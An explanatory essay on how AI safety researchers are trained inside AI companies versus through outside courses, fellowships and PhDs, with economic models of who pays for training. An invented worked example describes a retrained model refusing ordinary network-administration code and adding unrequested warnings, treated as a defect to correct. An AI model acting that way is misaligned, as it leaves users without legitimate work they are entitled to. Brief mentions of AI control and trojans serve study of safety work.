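# Training AI safety researchers: programmes inside deploying organisations and programmes led from outside

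## What counts as training inside or outside a deploying organisation

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for signs that a model is deceiving its users, and work out how to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check. Some people learn this work as employees of an organisation that puts AI systems into use. Others learn it through a university, a charity or a course. In a mixed form, an AI company funds and mentors outsiders without employing them. Where people train affects which models they can experiment on, what they can publish and who is likely to hire them.

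### What the work demands

Job adverts give a fair picture of the skills. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation in San Francisco, wants research engineers who can design and run experiments on large language models, build tools to train and evaluate models at scale, and turn the results into publishable research. The subjects include honesty, robustness and trojans (hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs), so the engineers also need to know how models fail. Hiring managers at more than ten organisations gave a similar account in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They had most trouble finding people who could lead work on their own. They wanted engineers with sound judgement about complex systems such as databases and machine learning pipelines.

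Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. The usual example is research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a guide by a research lead at the research group Timaeus, lists research skills but says they are much easier to describe than taste. FAR.AI, an independent research organisation, tells applicants in its *Research Engineer* advert that they will develop taste through regular project meetings and programming style through code review. It also expects them to spend part of their time studying machine learning and forming their own views on safety.

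No single route covers all of this. A course can teach the known failure modes in a few weeks, but it gives people little practice at choosing a question and none at changing a large production codebase. An engineer inside an AI company works on such a codebase every day but may never get a year to pursue a question the employer does not care about. A PhD student has that time but usually lacks access to the company's systems.

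Employers want different mixes of skills. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which draws on 31 interviews by the fellowship programme MATS, sorts researchers into Connectors, who define new research agendas, Iterators, who develop an agenda through experiments, and Amplifiers, who help a team grow. The large AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators to clear a backlog of experiments. That demand may be shifting. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS discussed how AI coding agents are lowering the engineering barrier to research. If he is right, training that mainly teaches people to write experiment code will become somewhat less valuable, and research taste will matter more.

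Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people should build their skills. The leaders most often named BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship and then MATS (80,000 Hours, *Survey results*, 2025). A charity or similar body runs each of the three. This is some evidence that employers value training run outside deploying organisations, but the ranking may only reflect the fact that job seekers can apply to these programmes and can't apply for an internal transfer.

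### Where the line falls

A deploying organisation is one that puts AI systems into use, whether it built them or bought them. The term covers frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. It also covers a bank that screens loan applications with a purchased model, or a hospital or ministry with a purchased chatbot. Staff at organisations that buy their models can learn a lot about how a model fails with real customers or patients, but they usually cannot retrain it or look inside it. Most of the published evidence comes from the frontier AI companies, and it may not apply to these buyers.

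Both kinds of organisation do implementation work, which means putting a safety method into a production system rather than testing it in research. A filter that catches dangerous requests in an experiment must also run quickly and cheaply without blocking too many harmless requests before anyone can use it on live traffic. People mostly learn how to do this work on the job.

The inside route is training in which the deploying organisation employs the trainee. It includes internal transfers, staff reading groups, and residencies, which are fixed-term salaried jobs on a company team's live projects. An outside-led route is run by a university, charity or other body that does not deploy the systems trainees study. A company fellowship is a fixed-term programme that an AI company runs and funds for people it does not employ. On-the-job training does not always count as inside training. For example,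 a junior engineer at FAR.AI learns at work from colleagues, but FAR.AI does not deploy the models the engineer studies.

It helps to ask who employs the trainee, who chooses the research question, which systems the trainee can access, and who decides what to publish. Labels like "fellow" and "resident" are less useful because programmes use them loosely.

| Route | Who employs the trainee? | Who chooses the question? | Which systems can the trainee touch? | Who decides what to publish? |
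|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | Nobody, or an unrelated employer | The course designers; the participant for any final project | Public models and prepared exercises | The participant, if there is anything to publish |
| Residencies | The deploying organisation | The host team | Internal models and code, as the project requires | The organisation |
| Internal transfers | The deploying organisation | The new team | Internal models and code, often including production | The organisation |
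| Independent fellowships | Usually nobody; the fellow lives on a stipend | The fellow and a mentor | Mostly open models and public interfaces | The fellow and the mentor |
| Company fellowships | Not the company | The fellow, usually from projects that company mentors propose | Mostly open models and public interfaces | The fellow and company mentors, with a public paper as the usual aim |
| PhDs | A university, or nobody if the student has a scholarship | The student and supervisor, within the terms of the grant | Open models and university computing | The student and supervisor |

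These are typical arrangements, and individual programmes differ from them. The residency row is based on OpenAI's programme, which pays residents full salaries and puts them on active team projects. For company fellowships, mentors at Anthropic pitch ideas that fellows then choose and shape. According to Anthropic's job description, fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. OpenAI (2026) states more explicitly that its fellows receive credits for its public interface and no access to internal systems.

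Employment and access tend to go together. A company can bind its employees to confidentiality and give them access to its systems, and it then has a say over what they publish. Company fellows get the company's money and mentors but have roughly an outsider's access, so their training is partly inside and partly outside the company.

### How the programmes arose

Volunteers organised the first AI Safety Camp, held in Gran Canaria in April 2018. Five teams spent ten days on problems that participants had proposed, and the event cost €11,572. A month earlier, OpenAI (2018) had announced its Scholars programme, which offered six to ten people from underrepresented groups stipends to study deep learning, not safety, remotely for three months. MATS began in autumn 2021 with a six-week, part-time trial under one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who was to choose scholars from the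 trial for a two-month research programme. Philanthropic money let MATS grow quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists three grants totalling $1,008,127 for the second cohort alone.

OpenAI replaced Scholars and its separate Fellows programme with the Residency, whose first cohort started in April 2022. Trainees now worked on live projects instead of following a curriculum, but the Residency was open to AI research and engineering in general. The Anthropic Fellows Program followed in early 2025, when Anthropic planned a pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 have since taken part, and the program has also broadened. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems as well as in safety and security, so Anthropic fellows can no longer all be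 counted as safety trainees. OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026 and scheduled it to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so it has no results yet.

### Who pays for training

A company has no obvious reason to pay to train people who can leave for a competitor. The economist Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, addressed this problem by distinguishing general from specific training. General training raises a worker's output at other firms at least as much as at the firm that provides it. Specific training raises it more at the firm that provides it. Research taste and the ability to run a sound experiment on a language model are general skills. Knowing how one company organises its training code, and whom to ask when it breaks, is a specific skill.

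In a competitive labour market, Becker reasoned, a firm that trains a worker in the first period breaks even when

MP′ + G = W + C.

Here MP′ is what the trainee could have produced by working instead of training, and W is the wage during training. C is the full cost of training, including the lost output. G is the present value of what the firm later earns from the worker above the wages it pays. If the skill is general, rival firms will offer a wage equal to the worker's full output after training. The training firm must match it, so G is zero and W = MP′ − C. The trainee bears the entire cost by accepting lower pay.

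If the skill is completely specific to the firm, no rival will pay extra for it, so the firm can collect a return on the training. But the firm loses its investment if the worker quits, and workers who paid for their own training lose theirs if the firm lays them off. Becker concluded that the two sides would share both the cost and the return. The trainee's wage is then W = MP′ − (1 − a)C, where MP′ is what the trainee could produce, C is the cost of training, and a is the fraction of the return that the firm collects. Suppose, for illustration, that a trainee could produce 100 and the training costs 30. The wage is 70 if the training is general, and 88 if it is specific and the firm collects 60% of the return. Becker also expected workers with specific training to quit less often.

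His example of an employer that ignored this logic was the United States military, which paid for much of its general training and then did not match civilian wages. It recruited "students" easily but lost many of its "graduates". Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. A charity that funds safety fellowships also pays for general training that graduates use elsewhere, but it intends them to leave.

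Profit-making firms also pay for general training. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) collects the evidence. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and sit an outside exam, so what they learn is largely general. Yet a 1991 survey put the average net cost to the employer at about DM 18,000 per apprentice per year. The figure depends heavily on the accounting. It falls to about DM 6,000 if one leaves out the cost of trainers who also do other work, and below zero if one also assumes that skilled workers produce twice what they earn. Even then, the largest firms were paying about DM 7,500. American temporary-work agencies also paid to teach clerical skills to people who owed them nothing afterwards.

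Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation is that wages often rise more slowly with skill than output does. A worker with training τ produces output f(τ) for a wage w(τ), so the firm keeps f(τ) − w(τ) before subtracting the cost of training, c(τ). In Becker's competitive market that gap is zero at every level of skill, and the firm has no reason to train anyone. If the gap widens as τ rises, the firm gains by training up to the point where c′(τ) = f′(τ) − w′(τ), where the next unit of training costs as much as it adds to the gap. A firm that underpays everyone by the same amount has no such reason to train, because it earns no more from a skilled worker than from an unskilled one.

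Several things can widen the gap. Changing jobs is costly, so a worker and a firm bargain over the worker's output, and the firm keeps part of any increase. General skills may be worth more when combined with firm-specific ones. The current employer may also know better than its rivals how able a worker is. *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), an earlier paper by the same two economists, describes this mechanism and finds support for it in German data.

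These models fit some of what the companies do, although they weren't designed with AI safety in mind. After four months, a company knows a good deal about a fellow that its rivals don't, and it can use that knowledge to make an offer. The public paper reduces that advantage because rivals can read it. The funding is harder to interpret. Anthropic's job description for its 2026 cohorts offers $3,850 a week, or roughly $16,700 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. For autumn 2026, MATS offers a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 for computing, plus housing and meals. Anthropic is clearly paying for general training, but a strong engineer might earn more elsewhere and would then be paying for part of the training through lower earnings, as Becker would expect. Anthropic's motive may also not be profit, since it said it started the programme partly to broaden the pool of safety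 researchers.

Acemoglu and Pischke also note that mentoring and advice are hard to specify in a contract and hard for outsiders to observe, so a firm can promise training and then use the trainee for ordinary production. This problem applies most to residencies.

### Terms for measuring results

Programmes report their results in several ways that are easy to confuse. The placement rate is the share of a programme's alumni who work in AI safety at a stated time. If 60 of 100 alumni do so two years after finishing, the two-year placement rate is 60%. The conversion rate is the share of trainees the host organisation then hires. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows joined it full-time. OpenAI states that its mentorship programmes produced more than 20 hires in three years, one in six of its technical staff, but these figures don't give a conversion rate because they leave out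 how many people went through the programmes.

Neither rate measures the programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a physicist finishes a fellowship and joins a safety team that would have hired her anyway. She raises the placement rate, but the programme may have had almost no effect on her career. The same problem affects capacity, the number of people a route adds to the field who can do useful safety research.

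Independence is the freedom to choose a question, publish the answer and criticise a developer without risking access or income. A researcher whose experiments depend on free credits from one AI company is not fully independent, even if she works at a university.

Retention can mean staying with an employer, staying in safety work, or staying in work independent of AI companies. A researcher who moves from Anthropic's safety staff to Google DeepMind's has left the employer but stayed in safety work. An academic safety researcher who takes a safety job at OpenAI also stays in safety work, but leaves independent work. An engineer who moves from safety research to product development at the same company has stayed only with the employer.

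## Courses and reading groups

Reading AI safety research with other people is an easy place to start because it takes a few hours a week and doesn't require access to a company's models. A reading group needs only papers and people willing to discuss them. A course adds a syllabus and usually a discussion leader, and a bootcamp adds weeks of full-time coding.

### How a reading group works

The organisers first decide who chooses the texts. At UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate group that studies what happens inside models, two academics and a doctoral student planned one or two papers a week. The *AI Safety Evals Reading Group*, which meets online every week to discuss ways of testing models, lets anyone suggest a paper or offer to present one. This keeps the group close to new research but gives beginners no order in which to learn the subject. The Carnegie AI Safety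 Initiative's eight-week *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025) started with what AI safety is and reached interpretability several weeks later.

The Berkeley organisers expect everyone to finish the reading before the meeting and bring questions, criticisms or connections to other work. At the 90-minute meeting, one member presents for 45 minutes and the group discusses the paper for the rest.

Some groups also have a facilitator who leads the discussion. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course, an expert answers technical questions, challenges participants' assumptions and connects the reading to current work at research organisations. For example, if a participant accepts a paper's claim that a model's written reasoning reveals what it plans to do, the facilitator can ask what result would have counted against the claim and whether the experiment could have produced it.

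Some courses end with a project. Berkeley students who want two units of course credit must do a group project. Voluntary projects are harder to get going. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes one student group's attempts. The organisers first offered an optional project during a reading break, and a few people expressed interest but nobody did one. They then held a small hackathon, without mentors, in the week before final exams, and two people came. They concluded that they should have made the project compulsory and said so at the start.

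Attendance can also fall. In *Alignment Reading Group Feedback*, a message to an Oregon State University mailing list, an organiser told members that fewer people were coming and asked whether the problem was the Friday slot or the heavy focus on interpretability.

### Groups inside companies

A short search found no public account of a standing safety reading group at an AI company or any other deploying organisation. Such groups may exist without anyone having written about them.

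In the closest account, members of DeepMind's alignment team, which works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, held a one-off discussion of a list of arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead to ruin. AGI means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, posted in August 2022, gives the views of eight team members, with a table that sorts their answers on each part of the list from agreement to disagreement.

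The team picked a text relevant to its own work. Members wanted to know which of the arguments worried them most and what they implied for the team's research. Outside groups more often pick texts to introduce a field or keep up with it.

Employees also have more unpublished material to draw on. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) says that Google DeepMind's safety team has access to frontier models and to information about how the company produced them, but not whether the team discusses this material in anything like a reading group. Outside groups can discuss what a company chooses to release, which sometimes includes early results. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team shares preliminary findings and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

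The DeepMind post shows that colleagues could disagree about a contested text and publish the disagreement, but it leaves out their names, so a reader can't tell whether junior staff contradicted senior staff. The colleagues were also judging general arguments about AGI, which is easier than criticising an employer's plans. Farquhar and Shah say that any member of the team can raise an objection and get a hearing, but they say it in a recruitment post. Members of an outside group don't have to speak in front of an employer, although some may hope to work for the company they are criticising.

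A team inside a company can act on a discussion directly. The person who ran the DeepMind survey later wrote that the team was working on basically everything it had listed as a possible implication, though it might have done that work anyway. Members of an outside group usually have to find a project and a mentor before they can follow up on an idea.

### Courses, university classes and bootcamps

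BlueDot Impact, a London charity, runs free online courses for groups of about eight. Each week participants read for two or three hours and then spend two hours in a live discussion. Most courses take either five weeks at about five hours a week or five days at about five hours a day. The technical safety course takes 30 hours and requires a basic understanding of how developers train language models. It covers training from human feedback, interpretability, evaluations and AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to get around its overseers). BlueDot says it has trained over 5,000 people since 2022, including those who took its governance and biosecurity courses.

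BlueDot Impact's course began as AGI Safety Fundamentals, run by the student group EA Cambridge. One early round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, according to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*. By 2023 the course consisted of eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, at around four hours a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*. BlueDot now offers the project as a separate 30-hour course, so people can finish the reading course without doing any research. In the project course, participants report their progress each week and join a one-hour check-in with an expert and about eight peers, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*.

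Outside courses often depend on people who work at AI companies. Richard Ngo designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. He was working at OpenAI when Filan interviewed him for *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), and he had earlier been a research engineer at DeepMind. Two Google DeepMind staff gave guest lectures at Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day course with three hours of lectures on each of the first four days.

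Universities have also started to teach AI safety as an ordinary class. Harvard's CS 2881, which ran in autumn 2025, also took students from MIT. Its teacher explained in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that applicants had to complete a first homework assignment to compete for a seat. Teachers can assign more work in a class like this than in a voluntary group because students are graded.

Participants in ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, spend most of their time coding. Its eighth bootcamp ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. ARENA received 571 applications; 27 people started and 26 finished. An optional first week covered neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) and evaluations. They spent the last week on a project of their own, for which ARENA encourages participants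 to try to reproduce the results of a published paper. On a typical day, participants work through coding exercises in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. One exercise is to build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch.

Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the five weeks. The average rose from 3.7 to 6.4 for interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations. Self-ratings measure confidence more directly than skill, and people who have just worked hard for five weeks have reason to feel they learned a lot. On average, participants thought learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all, more than the speed.

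ARENA isn't aimed at complete beginners. Eight of the 26 were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships, and twelve had or were studying for a PhD. ARENA planned about 30 places for its ninth bootcamp, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026. It pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend, so participants need to be able to go a month without pay. The Oxford group OAISI scheduled a shorter bootcamp, the two-week full-time ARBOx, for summer 2026 (*Apply for ARBOx4*).

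### Google DeepMind's public course

Google DeepMind's safety team has made a course for people outside the company. *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (Vika and Shah, 2025) describes 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises, with slides and a workbook, for students, researchers and professionals. The talks cover the evidence that the field is on a path to advanced AI, how such a system could pursue the wrong goal, and the team's technical and governance plans. The company's stated reason is that educating researchers about AGI safety is fundamental to developing AGI well (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*).

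A company's recorded talks let learners hear about the research from people who do it, which many reading groups can't offer. But learners can't question a recording, and they get the company's own account of its approach. A group could address both problems by watching a talk together and reading a critic alongside it.

### What reading cannot teach

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and Collins could easily tell whether someone had learned to build one, because it either worked or didn't.

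In summer 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each laboratory who else was working on it. To check that he had missed none, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. He found no others. He interviewed the scientists at length, usually touring the laboratory as well, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain.

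Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded after the Canadians had all learned through visits, phone calls or people moving between laboratories. Physicists also told him of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

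One reason was that even the people who had built the laser didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory sent others the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave them the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

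Rivalry also limited what scientists shared. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove you had done the work but never enough for someone else to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Scientists could therefore have written down some of what was missing, so not all of the failures show the limits of written instruction.

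Collins thought the laser was an unusually good case for his argument because the field was so new that physicists hadn't picked up the relevant skills as students, and because much of the skill was visible in the equipment. Machine learning also differs from laser research because researchers can publish their code and data for others to run, whereas physicists couldn't include a laser with an article. But published code doesn't usually show which experiments the researchers abandoned, or why they thought the question was worth a year of work.

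The failed go-betweens are probably the more useful warning for people who run courses. A facilitator who has only read the papers can explain them well and still be unable to teach someone how to do the research. BlueDot lets local groups reuse its discussion documents and facilitator training (BlueDot Impact, 2026), but a local group still has to find someone who has done the research.

When OpenAI set up the Residency, it gave a similar reason for dropping its curriculum. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said the aim was to teach the most important practical skills hands-on and as quickly as possible. OpenAI gave no evidence that the curriculum had failed. In the same announcement, a former scholar and fellow credited his mentor, the company's tools and its community with helping him acquire research taste, so the earlier programmes had also offered support beyond the curriculum.

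### What courses are good for

Courses can reach many people at low cost. A five-week BlueDot course includes about ten hours of live discussion, so a facilitator with eight participants spends about an hour and a quarter per person, plus preparation. The full cost per participant is harder to work out. BlueDot has raised $35 million and had 5,000 participants, but those figures don't show how much it spent on teaching.

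Courses and reading groups also bring in people who would not otherwise have met the subject. *AI Safety University Groups* describes a course that the effective altruism group at Georgia Tech ran for 33 people in early 2022. About 30 of them had no previous contact with the group. About 15 said afterwards that they planned to work in AI safety, though plans made at the end of a course are weak evidence about later careers.

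Courses and reading groups also give people a shared vocabulary. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who had already read some of the literature writes that the course gave him a working understanding of areas he had never seriously looked at. The unit on interpretability changed what he was working on. This fits Harry Collins's view of science, which he compared to learning a language or culture in *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (Physics Today, 2021). A newcomer who already knows what people mean by "AI control" can follow a project meeting on the first day and ask a sensible question, even if they have never run an experiment.

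## Residencies, internal transfers and embedded work

A newcomer who has finished a course can get research practice by taking a salaried job at an AI company. The company puts the newcomer on a team and relies on colleagues to correct mistakes as they come up. Companies publish little about how this works. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Residency, which trains AI researchers but does not focus on safety.

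### How OpenAI trains its residents

In a recorded information session from August 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), the programme's manager, Jacqueline Hehir, and a former resident, Hart Andrin, explained how OpenAI's six-month residency works. Applicants need no degree and no background in machine learning, but they do need linear algebra, statistics, probability and strong programming. OpenAI had hired professional poker players, who turned out to be good at statistics. The interviews test mathematics and coding, whichever team the applicant might join. Hehir said the bar was as high as for permanent staff, but that residents had different interviews because the usual ones would favour people already trained in machine learning.

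Google DeepMind's safety team, which hires permanent staff, selects people differently. Farquhar and Shah say the team reads each applicant's CV and a short note on why they want the job, then holds a brief screening interview. Fairly few candidates go on to about four more interviews, and very few reach a final round that matches them with a team. Candidates may use AI coding agents as much as they like in the engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who don't use them to fail. These interviews therefore test how well someone can direct an agent and check its work.

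At OpenAI, Hehir matches each resident to a team by asking what interests them, and she gave safety as one example. But some teams have no room for anyone new, whether resident or permanent, and OpenAI replaced fixed cohorts with rolling start dates partly to follow the teams' needs. Applicants also choose with little information, since much of the research is confidential even after they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Andrin said that before he joined he couldn't have named the team he wanted, because he didn't know what any of them did. A resident who hopes to learn safety research therefore depends on a safety team having a place at the right time.

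The resident works closely with a mentor for the first 60 to 90 days, and the mentor helps the resident through the early weeks of a first project. The resident then takes on a larger project that the team considers important, and the mentor acts more like a coach and doesn't assign daily tasks.

Andrin described a typical project, although he hadn't worked on it himself. A language model solves a mathematics problem in steps, and the researchers train a second model to judge whether each step is correct. They then generate many solutions and pick the one the second model rates highest. A resident on such a project would collect the data, train the second model, work out why the results differed from what the team expected, and decide what to try next.

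Residents also have to cope with code that their colleagues keep changing. Andrin said that things often broke because several people had changed the software at once, and that a new resident could stay stuck for days or weeks. He advised finding the person who made the change and asking for an explanation. Someone working alone from published code can't easily get such help.

Code review is a standard part of working in shared code, though neither speaker described it. A colleague reads each proposed change before it goes in and asks for corrections. A reviewer might point out that an evaluation script counts a crashed run as a safe answer, which would make the model look safer than it is. The newcomer learns to look for that error and sees that the team cares about it.

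Residents give presentations halfway through and at the end. OpenAI wants them to stay, and Hehir said that they don't compete with each other for a fixed number of jobs. She called the conversion rate really high but gave no figure. She said that OpenAI doesn't aim for 100%, because it knowingly takes some risks when it picks residents.

She did say that every resident who received an offer of a permanent job had accepted it. That is the acceptance rate, which is easy to mistake for the conversion rate, the share of all residents who take permanent jobs. If OpenAI made offers to 20 of 30 residents and all 20 accepted, the acceptance rate would be 100% and the conversion rate 67%. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that nearly every resident who performs well gets an offer, which leaves open how many perform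 well. The article draws on the same information session, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Numbers, pay and the safety share

The programme has grown. OpenAI's earlier mentorship programmes produced more than 20 hires, who made up one in six of its technical staff, which implies a total of little more than 120. By 2024 OpenAI was taking a little over 30 residents a year, with 10 to 20 there at any one time. Lazarus puts the yearly intake at about 30.

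OpenAI's page for the role listed a salary of $17,500 a month for six months, equivalent to $210,000 a year. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026) advertised permanent jobs for an early-career cohort at $295,000 a year. The gap fits Becker's account of general training, but the salaries come from different years, and the early-career cohort may have been more productive from the start. OpenAI listed high-level results in mathematics and programming competitions among the things it looked for in that cohort.

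OpenAI hasn't said how many residents join its safety teams, though one person from the earlier programmes was due to return in 2022 as a researcher on the Alignment team.

The Anthropic Residency offers paid placements of six weeks to six months to professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety work. Residents work with frontier models on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, and they have a mentor and time set aside for private study. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The deadline for the current round of applications is 22 November 2026.

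Anthropic reasons that senior people in quantitative fields are often already good at judging what is worth doing, but need to learn about frontier AI before they can apply that judgement. That may be right, but research taste might not carry over easily. Collins's physicists were also experienced, and they still needed help from someone who had built the laser. Anthropic plans for the mentor to provide that help. The programme has no published results yet.

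Some Anthropic programmes with similar names have little to do with safety. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes four-month contracts for scientists and scholars to build tests and datasets of hard problems in their own fields. Anthropic already uses work by the first group in training its model Claude. These fellows may learn a lot about how models fail, but their job is to help improve Claude's reasoning.

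### Moving to safety from another team

When an engineer transfers internally, the new team can look at their past work and ask colleagues about it, so it has less need for an entry test. The engineer also brings company-specific skills that the company has already paid for and can't get by hiring from outside.

MATS Research has published the most useful evidence on this route. In the last quarter of 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, charities, think tanks, government bodies and other organisations. John Teichman alone conducted and analysed the interviews and wrote the report. He calls it a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, so it doesn't show how many interviewees held each view. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS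 also runs a fellowship and raises money for it, so it has a stake in what employers say they need.

According to the report, frontier AI companies treat safety research and implementation as separate jobs. Implementers usually need senior software engineering skills that take years in industry to build. The companies fill these jobs mostly from their existing engineers. Outside fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they know a subject such as model evaluation well. The report also claims that implementation work cannot be studied outside frontier companies.

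Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, described a similar need to Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025. He said his team had plenty of ideas, but getting them into the product was harder. Over the previous year or two, he said, the team had come to need more people who would do the obvious thing and see it through, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah wrote that they expected implementation to take up a growing share of the team's effort.

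An engineer who transfers usually has the opposite gap from a fellow. She can change the production code safely but may not know how a model could learn to hide bad behaviour, or why a test might miss it. A short course could probably cover much of that, while teaching a fellow the codebase would take longer.

No AI company appears to publish how many engineers transfer to safety teams, what training they get when they arrive, or how many later go back to product work. The claim that companies mostly hire internally is plausible, but it is based on what hiring managers told MATS about their practices rather than on a count of hires.

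### One safety change, step by step

Shah explained that implementation is hard because a company like Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The model has to follow instructions, behave safely, run fast and speak many languages, and Shah guessed that there were about a hundred such requirements. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly interfere with others.

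Suppose a company wants its assistant to stop helping people attack computer networks. The team trains the model on examples of refusing such requests, then runs the old and new versions through the same tests. The new version helps with 1% of the attack requests, down from 8%, but completes only 66% of the coding tasks, down from 70%. (These numbers are invented.)

There are 500 coding tasks, so the new version completes 20 fewer. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so the engineer can check which results changed. She finds that 24 tasks went from pass to fail and only 4 went the other way, which is very unlikely to be chance, whereas a gap of 20 could easily be chance if each version had attempted a different set of 500. When she reads the 24 failures, she sees that the model now refuses to write ordinary tools that network administrators use. It has also started adding warnings when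 the user asked for code alone, which lowers its score for following instructions.

She adds training examples of legitimate security work and retrains the model. Then she has to repeat all the tests, including the factuality tests that the first version passed, because the correction could have its own side effects. She also holds back some test questions until the end. Otherwise she might keep adjusting the model until it did well on those questions without becoming safer in general, a mistake that Shah said his team had to guard against.

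The team could instead leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it. Shah said that companies can update filters much more easily than the weights and can aim them at particular problems, though filters can't solve everything. A related method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether a conversation is about a cyberattack. Google DeepMind set up an applied interpretability team to put methods like this into production. A probe doesn't change the model's answers, so it shouldn't make the model worse at coding or facts, but it can still block people who have done nothing wrong.

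Suppose the assistant receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is part of an attack. The probe catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless requests. Each day it will flag 950 attacks and about 50,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct. On a research test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, over 99% of the same probe's flags would be correct. An engineer who sees the real traffic would probably send flagged requests to a slower and more accurate check instead of blocking them all.

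The probe also has to run inside the code that serves the model to users, which engineers have optimised heavily for speed. A member of the applied interpretability team had already worked with Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety team on protections of this kind for less serious policy violations. That work required solving several awkward infrastructure problems, but later projects can reuse the result. The interpretability team also tests its methods against simple alternatives, such as changing the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model). If the simple alternative works as well, the team thinks it should move to another problem.

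MATS's claim that nobody can study implementation outside frontier companies looks too strong. A student could retrain an open model, compare the two versions on the same tasks and train a probe, all on university computers. She couldn't see the real mix of requests or work in the production code, and she wouldn't learn how to persuade another team to accept her change. The MATS report suggests giving fellows a large shared codebase in which they could practise proposing changes and working around other people's, so its author seems to think people can learn some of this outside those companies.

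Outsiders can also get into this kind of work. The applied interpretability team advertised publicly for people with experience of machine learning engineering and some interpretability research. New hires would spend about half their time on new research and half on implementing existing methods. The team warned that they would have much less autonomy than in a typical PhD and that some of the engineering would be tedious. It was to start with just two people working on projects together, so a new hire would get close supervision.

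### Hospitals, banks, charities and government

Organisations that buy AI systems also need people who understand how those systems fail. But no hospital, bank or ministry appears to have published an account of an apprenticeship in AI safety research. The closest evidence is about responsible AI, a broader field that also covers fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies. More than 120 of the studies found that even people with responsible AI duties often lacked the knowledge or training to carry them out. In one, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to justify the model. The review also describes people learning on the job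 from mentors, peers and groups of colleagues with similar duties, which resembles how people learn at AI companies.

A few of the studies covered finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Companies in these fields often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. In more recent studies, staff in health and finance more often have an explicit duty to work with doctors or other specialists to design explanations of a model's output.

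These findings are better evidence of what training is missing than of which training works. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. The review also excluded studies that looked only at public-sector developers, so it provides little evidence about ministries.

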